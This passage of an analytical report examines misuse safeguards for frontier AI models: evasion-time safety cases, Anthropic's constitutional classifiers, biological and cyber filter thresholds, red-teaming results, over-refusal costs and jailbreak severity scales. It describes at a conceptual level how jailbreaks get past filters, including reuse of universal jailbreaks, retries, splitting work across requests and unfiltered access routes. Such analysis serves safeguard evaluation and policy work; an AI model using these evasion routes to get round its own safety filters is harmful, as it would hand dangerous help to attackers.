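An outsider could check some of the evidence fairly easily, including the testers' qualifications, their pay and how often the developer applied fixes. But several branches of the tree end in the words "Expert assessment". The claim that only one pathway matters is especially important, because if experts have overlooked another, the red team will have measured the wrong thing. A developer that writes its own safety case also has an interest in choosing agreeable experts. AISI recommends showing the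 argument to third parties for criticism and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

A safety case for one deployment doesn't automatically cover another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends a separate assessment for each major configuration, because companies may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. If bans account for 54 of 120 days of evasion, for example, a platform that doesn't enforce bans provides only 66 days. The GovAI proposal notes that current evaluations largely neglect access controls and monitoring after release, so Clymer and colleagues' separate test for bans addresses a gap.

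### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their uplift model. They say some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The right-hand column gives an example of how each assumption might instead understate it.

| Assumption | How it might understate the risk |
|---|---|
| Novices need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm | A quicker method would not count as an attempt |
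| A fixed number of attempts occur, spread evenly over the year | A public jailbreak could attract many attackers at once |
| Attempts are independent | One shared jailbreak could help all of them |
| The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It could also persuade more people to try |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They could skip the requests that are hardest to get answered |
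| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | A well-organised group could use more answers |

The fourth assumption can make a large difference. If the model doubles the number of attempts in the worked example, and the extra attempts would not happen without AI, the required evasion time rises from 155 to 197 days. The developer can reduce the danger from the sixth assumption by setting the number of requests to the most an attacker could use.

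Clymer and colleagues warn that if every assumption is conservative, evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily. They call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

### Threats that don't fit the model

Evasion time works best as a target when an attack requires months of work and hundreds of answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that require only a few requests. In the earlier calculation, bans delayed an attacker by 54 days because one came after about every ten answers. An attacker who needs only five answers could finish before the first ban.

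Fast attacks cause a similar problem. If an attacker can do serious damage within three days of finding a jailbreak, neither a one-month nor a one-week deadline will prevent the damage. The safeguards have to stop the attacker at the first attempt, or the developer has to restrict access in advance. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats for future work.

When a threat has many routes to harm, it is hard to choose representative requests. The paper suggests testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with the others. But this may be the wrong standard for cybersecurity, where blocking everything close to legitimate work would also block defenders.

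The safety case also covers only novices. Suppose two of the 20 attackers each year are specialists who are willing to spend a year on average and can get round the safeguards in 30 days. With the other inputs unchanged, those two would add about $5.6 million of harm a year, nearly three times the tolerance. A developer worried about specialists needs a separate estimate of their evasion time, from testers with comparable skills.

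Ransomware has several of these features. In SaferAI's model of attacks on small companies, each gang makes about 200 attempts a year. A gang that spent 120 days developing a jailbreak and reused it for every attempt would average only about 14 hours of evasion work per attempt. Evasion time can still deter a gang from starting, but only repeated fixes and bans can force it to spend much time on later attempts. For this kind of crime, a detection target for whole campaigns is more useful than a target for evasion time.

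### Evidence on real attackers' effort

Data for these calculations are still scarce. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes this partly to the speed of AI development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect systematic data on how well they work.

Evasion time can change quickly. For certain types of harmful request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the worked example, a 40-fold increase in evasion time, from three days to 120, would cut the added harm from about $41 million a year to $4.7 million. Expert hours don't translate directly into novice days, however. A novice would usually need longer to invent a jailbreak, but might need only minutes to copy a published one.

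*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore tests models against jailbreaks that are already widely accessible. FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard that requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of these jailbreaks. Several frontier models don't meet it. If a model fails against a jailbreak that anyone can look up, a long evasion time measured with other techniques means little. Passing wouldn't prove that evasion takes 155 days, though, since an attacker might find a jailbreak outside the set.

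*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) represents safeguards with a simple multiplier. It starts from the same kind of harm estimate as SaferAI and multiplies it by an "exposure scalar" that depends on how the developer releases the model. The scalar is 1 for public access through an API (an interface for other software), is lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. These values are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, and they say that the evidence is weakest for this part of the risk model.

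Measured evasion times could supply those values. Suppose public access gives 120 days of evasion time and identity checks raise it to 155. In the worked example, the added harm falls from $4.7 million to $2 million, so restricted access would have a value of about 0.43. For attackers willing to spend a year on average, the same checks would give a value of about 0.58, because a 35-day delay discourages fewer of them. A developer that uses one multiplier for all attackers would overestimate how well the checks work against the most patient ones.

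## Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical misuse

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it had to make an argument similar to AISI's safety case for a hypothetical developer, but about a real product. It was particularly worried that people with only basic scientific training might use the model to help them build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

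Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, but it couldn't rule this out, so it added them as a precaution. In a trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using a version of the model without safeguards averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25%. The ratio of 2.53 was just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained critical errors. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the new filters at first covered only biological weapons.

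### What "robust to persistent attempts" meant

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" these capabilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. Anthropic rejected stricter readings that would require it to block unlikely paths too, or stop every attempt. It counted only harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools available in 2023.

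The report contains most parts of a complete mitigation objective, but not the level of performance:

| Part | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|
| Actors | Individuals or groups with basic scientific training |
| Unit | A weapons project lasting weeks or months, with dozens of questions to the model |
| Required performance | "Significant obstacles" |
| Deadline for fixing a jailbreak | Often 1–10 days, but weeks or months for fundamental flaws |
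| Confidence | Not stated |
| False-positive ceiling | An internal target, not published |

Anthropic explains that it couldn't base a numerical target on real-world statistics, because nobody has shown empirically how much AI helps people build biological or chemical weapons. That is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the risk. But Anthropic could still have set a target for something it can measure, such as the time skilled testers need to find a jailbreak, and explained why it considered that time long enough.

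Anthropic published one forecast, which was that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. If a novice needed help on 20 separate days, because each answer led to laboratory work and then to new questions, collecting that help would take 100 to 200 days at the forecast rate. A novice who could ask everything in one afternoon would only have to wait for the next jailbreak. The forecast therefore implies a large reduction in risk only if attackers need repeated help.

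### Why Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks

Experts told Anthropic that making biological and chemical weapons takes a lot of time and skill and often fails. A novice would probably need the model's help many times, so a jailbreak that works on nearly every question is far more useful than one that extracts a single answer.

Suppose a project requires answers to 30 questions, and a jailbreak's success on each is independent of the others. A jailbreak that works on 99% of questions would have a 0.99^30, or 74%, chance of getting all 30 answers. One that works on half of questions would have about a one-in-a-billion chance. When Anthropic adopted its standard, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and use, and the main aim was to change that. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the measures aren't meant to defend against non-universal jailbreaks.

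This reasoning is weaker when attackers can retry. If the half-effective jailbreak gets five independent attempts at each question, the chance of obtaining all 30 answers rises to 39%.

A focus on universal jailbreaks works badly when an attacker needs only a few answers, as does a target for evasion time. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step has a 50% chance of getting help from a jailbreak that works half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that even a novice might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely than sustained use, though it isn't confident of this, and it excluded such short interactions from its main analysis. It is also less sure of its protection against weapons that its filters weren't designed to cover.

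### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic's filters are *constitutional classifiers*, separate language models that check what users send and what the main model writes. Their "constitution" is a written description of three kinds of use: prohibited, possibly acceptable but related to the threat, and clearly acceptable. Anthropic uses it to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trains the classifiers on these examples. The middle category helps the classifiers learn to distinguish weapons work from ordinary biology.

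Checking the answer as well as the request can catch misuse even when the request is disguised, because a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous information. In 2024, Anthropic planned to have the output classifier update its score as the model wrote, so that users wouldn't have to wait for a check of the complete answer.

Anthropic added slower offline monitoring, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and hired companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It also exempted some vetted customers from the filters because their legitimate work would otherwise trigger them.

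### What the tests found

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack an early prototype. In over 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that extracted nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But that result applies only to the prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version with an acceptable refusal rate reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing.

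Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the filters on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

Anthropic argues that successful jailbreaks also make the model less useful, since the answers usually contained less detail than an unguarded model's. The jailbroken answers scored lower on average on seven of the eight questions, but slightly higher on the other (4.8 against 4.4). Participants also had no reason to improve an answer once it passed. Better evidence comes from a trial in which novices used a known jailbreak to plan how to acquire a virus and did no better than people with only the internet. However, with eight people in each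 group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against generalising from this one jailbreak.

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested the classifiers it planned to deploy. They blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts built from 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the previous system, which cut the share that got through by about three quarters. These results are encouraging, but they cover only known attacks, and the 10,000 attempts are far from independent because they share 25 questions.

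Another experiment tested quick repairs to the filters. Training on variations of earlier attacks reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took less than an hour to create, although testing and deploying it could take days. But the share of questions wrongly flagged in a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, evaluates each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless out of context. A first stage that uses little compute checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the first stage has to be sensitive, even if that causes many false alarms. The system also uses *probes*, small classifiers that take the main model's internal activity as input.

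| | First system (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Over 3,000 hours, on the prototype | Over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreak with detail close to an unguarded model's | None found | None found |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% refused |
| Computing cost | 23.7% added | One-fortieth of that of a simpler design that reads whole exchanges |

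The two compute figures can't be compared directly because they use different baselines, but the change in refusals is clearer. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the first system would have refused about 38,000 more and the successor about 5,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* removes much of the practical objection to filtering this narrow subject, but the red-team results don't measure how much annual risk remains.

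### What Anthropic learned after release

In February 2026, Anthropic compared its forecast about public jailbreaks with what had happened. Its *Risk Report* (2026) says the company had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, which is better than one day in ten. But testers had found jailbreaks privately, and fixing those took longer than Anthropic had hoped. Attackers could have found the same flaws before Anthropic fixed them. A more informative measure would be the share of days on which any universal jailbreak known to Anthropic, public or private, remained unfixed. The report doesn't give this figure.

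Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring because the results weren't useful enough to act on. In 2025 it had described this monitoring as a way to estimate how often people got past the filters. It now relies more on paid testers and on searches of places where criminals trade jailbreaks. Over 100 testers are active each month, with rewards of up to $45,000. Anthropic admits that if its searches find nothing, it may only be because it couldn't get into the right places.

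The filters also don't apply to everyone. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a version of Claude for people with US security clearances doesn't require the filters. Anthropic had tightened the exemption process in November 2025 by approving individuals at large organisations instead of whole organisations.

A larger gap was accidental. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the classifiers had not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. About 50,000 people were involved. Anthropic was already sending identical test prompts through several cloud platforms to check that the filters worked on each, but those tests evidently missed this route.

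A small gap in a filter's coverage can let through more misuse attempts than the filter's own errors do. If a filter blocks 99.7% of the attempts it screens but 2% of all attempts arrive by an unfiltered route, the share that gets through rises from 0.3% to 2.3%. A mitigation objective should therefore cover every route to the model. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that after discovering the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

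### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The new version has separate capability thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's later documents call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Main actors | People with basic technical training | Moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert support |
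| Harm | Potentially catastrophic | Potentially far worse than COVID-19 |
| Safeguards in February 2026 | ASL-3 filters and related measures | Mainly tests of the model's capabilities |

For known weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using their products or stealing their models. This is closer to a limit on residual risk than the old demand for robustness was, because it also counts theft and misuse by exempt customers. But the policy doesn't define "significantly", so it allows very different targets. Suppose a model without safeguards would triple the chance of an attack. Safeguards would have to remove 95% of the added risk if a 10% increase is acceptable, but only half if a doubling is acceptable.

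Anthropic concluded in February that it met this standard and that the remaining risk was "very low but not negligible". It was still unsure whether its models had crossed CB-1. That spring it released a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. By then its models had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the new model's assessment.

CB-2 depends much more on the capability tests. In February, Anthropic's filters did not target all the uses that could contribute to novel weapons. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty, because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. Extending the filters could obstruct valuable biology research, and the company wasn't sure that society would benefit on balance. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

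The focus on universal jailbreaks would be a poor basis for protections against misuse by experts. Experts need fewer answers than novices and can make their requests look like normal research, a problem that Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges. These protections would have to rely more on vetting customers and investigating patterns of use.

Anthropic changed the CB-2 definition in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that a model now meets the definition only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition ignores other ways a model could help. The objection is strong because a model that made an existing team of experts several times faster could be very dangerous without replacing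 any of them.

The threshold also works only if the tests show what a model can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic had developed no new automated CB-2 tests since at least 28 May 2026. The reviewers also estimated that human participants in one biology task had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the comparison could make the model look less capable than it is.

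### Is there a numerical target?

Anthropic has published block rates, refusal rates and hours of red-teaming, but no minimum detection rate, required evasion time or annual probability of catastrophe. It rates residual risk in words, not numbers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, promises safeguards at least as robust as the initial constitutional classifiers, but says the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

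Nobody could promise that, but Anthropic could still set a target without guaranteeing it. It could require a certain result in regular tests and commit to restricting access whenever the filters fell short. Its promise about the initial classifiers already implies comparing the filters with some standard, though it hasn't said which test it would use.

Choosing a test for the filters is getting harder as red-teaming becomes automated. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with human participants in its bounty programme, using eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and took 24 to 48 hours where the bounties took weeks to months. If attackers gain similar tools, the 50 hours that people needed in the 2025 challenge will be weak evidence of how long the filters can hold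 them off. A target for evasion time would have to specify which tools the testers use.

### What a laboratory trial implies for the target

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best public evidence on how much models help novices. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. The trial measured whether participants could do the laboratory work, unlike trials that grade written plans.

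In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about nine people in total succeeded. The language-model group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their chance of success.

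To see how this uncertainty affects a safeguard target, suppose that an attacker's overall chance of success changes by the same factor as their chance of success at one task, and that the number of attempts stays constant. Suppose also that the developer will accept added harm of at most 10% of the harm expected without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Effect on the chance of success | Share of added harm that safeguards must remove |
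|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, low end | × 0.74 | None |
| Laboratory trial, central estimate | × 1.4 | 75% |
| Anthropic's trial of written plans with Opus 4 | × 2.53 | 93% |
| Laboratory trial, high end | × 2.62 | 94% |

The same experiment is consistent both with needing no safeguards and with needing safeguards that remove 94% of the added harm. If a weapon required five independent tasks and the model helped equally with each, the central estimate would become 1.4^5, or 5.4, and the required share would rise to 98%. The trial gives little support for such a large combined effect, since the language-model group completed the whole series slightly less often than the other group, but it had too few successes to rule one out.

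Judging a model by written plans may exaggerate its usefulness, because a good plan doesn't give a novice the practical skill to carry it out. But the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since released much more capable ones, so a developer setting a target today should not treat the trial's central estimate as an upper limit.

How cautious a developer should be depends partly on how much legitimate use a filter blocks. When a filter refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a developer can reasonably aim for the top of the range even if the uplift turns out to be small. A broad filter for novel weapons could block a great deal of legitimate research, so uncertainty about uplift there is a stronger argument for giving vetted scientists access than for refusing everyone.

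## Claude Fable 5's cyber filters and the cost of blocking defenders

Cybersecurity requests are harder to filter than requests about biological weapons, because defenders of computer systems ask for much the same help as attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had to decide how much defensive work to block. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted defenders.

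According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 routes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers) to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, rather than simply refusing them.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

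Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In its own tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier before the relaunch that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

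The 99% figure covers a single technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested. The fix also reduces risk very little. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities, so if Anthropic's tests are right, the technique gave attackers almost no advantage even before the fix.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified the 99% figure. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

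*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a broader test of the safeguards, in which FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, combining more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attacks were independent, 1,500 failures would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of such attacks work. The real uncertainty is larger because the attacks reuse the same techniques. FAR.AI also counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain, so one that works on 70% would not be counted.

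### Four categories of cyber request

After the relaunch, Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish. An activity is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders have a use for it.

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power supply | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (staging a break-in to test security); developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
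| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Installing security patches; responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Debugging malware is prohibited, but the similar task of taking malware apart to see how it works is classed as benign. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software to test whether it works. Anthropic blocks these because it judges that attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

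Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and to let it find the rest, since defenders need to know what to fix. This rule follows the logic of uplift, but it is hard to apply because a request to check code for flaws doesn't indicate how difficult they are to find. The classifier may not be able to distinguish the two kinds of vulnerability until Fable 5 has started to describe one.

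### What a 99% detection rate would count

These categories determine which requests count toward the denominator of a detection rate. Suppose two developers each test their filters on 200 prohibited requests and 800 high-risk dual-use requests. Developer A promises to catch only the prohibited requests, and Developer B promises to catch both kinds.

| | Prohibited requests blocked | High-risk requests blocked | Reported detection rate |
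|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 198 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 99% (198 of 200) |
| Developer B | 198 of 200 | 792 of 800 | 99% (990 of 1,000) |

Both developers report their figures honestly, but Developer A catches only 68% of misuse as Developer B defines it. A regulator that required "99% detection of cyber misuse" without defining misuse would treat the two developers as equal.

Anthropic's rule on vulnerabilities also changes the denominator over time. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 harmful test requests are for vulnerabilities only Fable 5 can find. The filter blocks 60% of those and 99% of the others, or about 95% overall. If a rival then releases a model that can find the same vulnerabilities, those 100 requests become low-risk and drop out of the calculation. The detection rate rises to 99% although the filter hasn't changed.

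Anthropic designed these classifiers to exclude some crimes, including fraud and social engineering without malware, though separate classifiers block some out-of-scope requests. SaferAI's nine attack scenarios include invoice fraud by phishing, so the cyber classifiers might not cover all nine even if they scored perfectly.

The number of failures a developer reports also depends on how it defines a failure. When a researcher claimed in a post to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. In the company's view, a jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. This definition is sensible for estimating risk, but a developer that applies it after seeing each result can report fewer failures.

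### Scoring a request by its content

Anthropic's categories depend mostly on the kind of activity. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, February 2026) proposed scoring each request on five parameters instead. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, an AI security company. They gave three frontier models two requests for the same actions, introduced differently, and all three models refused one and carried out the other. They recommend judging a request by its technical content because an attacker can easily lie about its purpose.

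The actions in their example were searching a company's cloud storage for passwords and keys, then deleting the logs. Cybersecurity experts rated them as follows:

| Parameter | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user is an attacker | Moderate |
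| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Low |

Linder and colleagues also show how a small addition to a request changes its rating. Scanning private code for common vulnerabilities contributes minimally to an attack. The contribution becomes meaningful if the user also asks for an exploit, and close to full automation if the user asks the model to find targets and attack them. Under Anthropic's categories, the scan would be low-risk if other models could do it, and Anthropic would aim to block the other two requests.

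The main difference is that Linder and colleagues weigh the benefit to defenders separately for each request. A developer can then choose a policy that suits its risk tolerance. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* gives the example of a strict policy that allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It warns that this policy would block a lot of legitimate work.

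The framework doesn't contain a safeguard target, but it could make targets comparable. For example, two developers could both promise to block 99% of requests that make at least a meaningful contribution to an attack and carry at least medium risk. Linder and colleagues report that experts disagreed only slightly about how much a request contributes, but experts still have to label requests by hand.

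The framework is also applied to each request in isolation, so an attacker can get around it by splitting the work across several requests, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore much better suited to setting targets for individual requests than for campaigns.

Anthropic thinks that whether penetration testing and exploit development are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing them and with whose permission, and the text of a request can't prove either. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes an Anthropic programme that gives vetted defenders reduced safeguards on some models.

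### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe. This blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the *safety margin*. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more disguised attacks. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches tasks that are probably harmless. Anthropic classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

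The cost is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a service receives 100,000 cybersecurity requests a day, of which 100 come from attackers, and the developer can choose between two settings:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attack requests blocked | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 2% | 10% |
| Legitimate requests blocked per day | about 2,000 | about 10,000 |

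The wide margin stops nine more attack requests a day and blocks about 8,000 more legitimate ones, or nearly 890 for each extra attack request it stops. If each wrongful block costs a defender $5 of time, the wide margin is worthwhile only if stopping an attack request prevents more than about $4,400 of harm on average. That could easily be true of requests for ransomware, but not of requests to scan a public website.

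Unrepaired flaws may cost more than the time defenders lose. In the earlier ransomware example, 200 campaigns a year cause $200 million of added harm if nobody stops them. If the narrow margin stops 90% of campaigns and the wide margin stops 99%, the wide margin reduces the remaining added harm from $20 million to $2 million. But suppose the narrow margin would let defenders repair enough flaws to lower the criminals' chance of success without AI from 5% to 4%. That would prevent about $20 million of damage a year, slightly more than the $18 million that the wide margin saves.

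A tolerance for added harm doesn't capture this loss, because blocked defenders are no worse off than they were before the model existed. Only the objective's false-positive ceiling can limit the loss, and that ceiling should apply to defenders' requests rather than to all traffic.

A wide margin can't stop every attack either. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. This rules out a target of blocking 100% of attacks, but a 99% target is still possible because the existence of prompts that get past the guardrails doesn't determine how often attackers find them.

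### How often the filters stop defenders

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 passed requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to CSO, a cybersecurity magazine. Attacks are rare, so nearly all of these sessions were probably legitimate. The successor to Anthropic's original biology filters refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the 5% figure covers several subjects and counts sessions rather than individual requests. The 5% figure also predates the July classifier, which flags more harmless requests.

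The average fallback rate across all users is a poor measure of what security professionals experience. If 2% of sessions involve security work and half of those fall back to Opus 4.8, they add only one percentage point to the overall rate. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later classed incident response as benign in its published list, so at least some of these blocks were false positives by its own definition.

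Other users had similar complaints. The classifier switched Resilient Cyber's writer to Opus 4.8 while he was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, had said at launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back over time.

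Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. According to TechSpot, Anthropic attributes the drop to better classifiers with fewer false positives.

A fall in interventions doesn't by itself show that a classifier has improved. In the example above, a developer that moved from the wide margin back to the narrow one would block 79% fewer requests but miss ten attack requests a day instead of one. To show that Fable 5.1's classifiers are better and not just more lenient, Anthropic would have to publish detection rates for both versions on the same test.

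### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

A filter that misses 1% of requests might let through harmless scans or working ransomware. Anthropic drafted the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to describe such differences in severity. Its five levels run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, up to CJS-3 for high severity and CJS-4 for critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

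Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily attackers can obtain it.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. For other jailbreaks, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

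Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how the rating depends on timing. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbroken model that finds it today gets CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and an attacker gains nothing from the model's help.

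By the same rule, the Amazon technique would probably be CJS-0, the lowest rating on Anthropic's own scale, since Anthropic found that other models could do everything the technique unlocked. Yet Fable 5 was off the market for nearly three weeks because of Amazon's finding. The low rating may be correct, but the contrast is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to do the rating. Resilient Cyber compares AI companies that own such a scale to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, and would prefer that an independent standards body run it.

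Adding the scores can also give strange results. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability is as serious as Log4Shell was in 2021. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the level for a new, critical flaw in widely used software. Conversely, a jailbreak with a small capability gain can score points for being broad, easy and public.

The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework, which addresses this second problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores four nearly identical axes from zero to three, and capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the result. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

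### Could the scale set a deadline?

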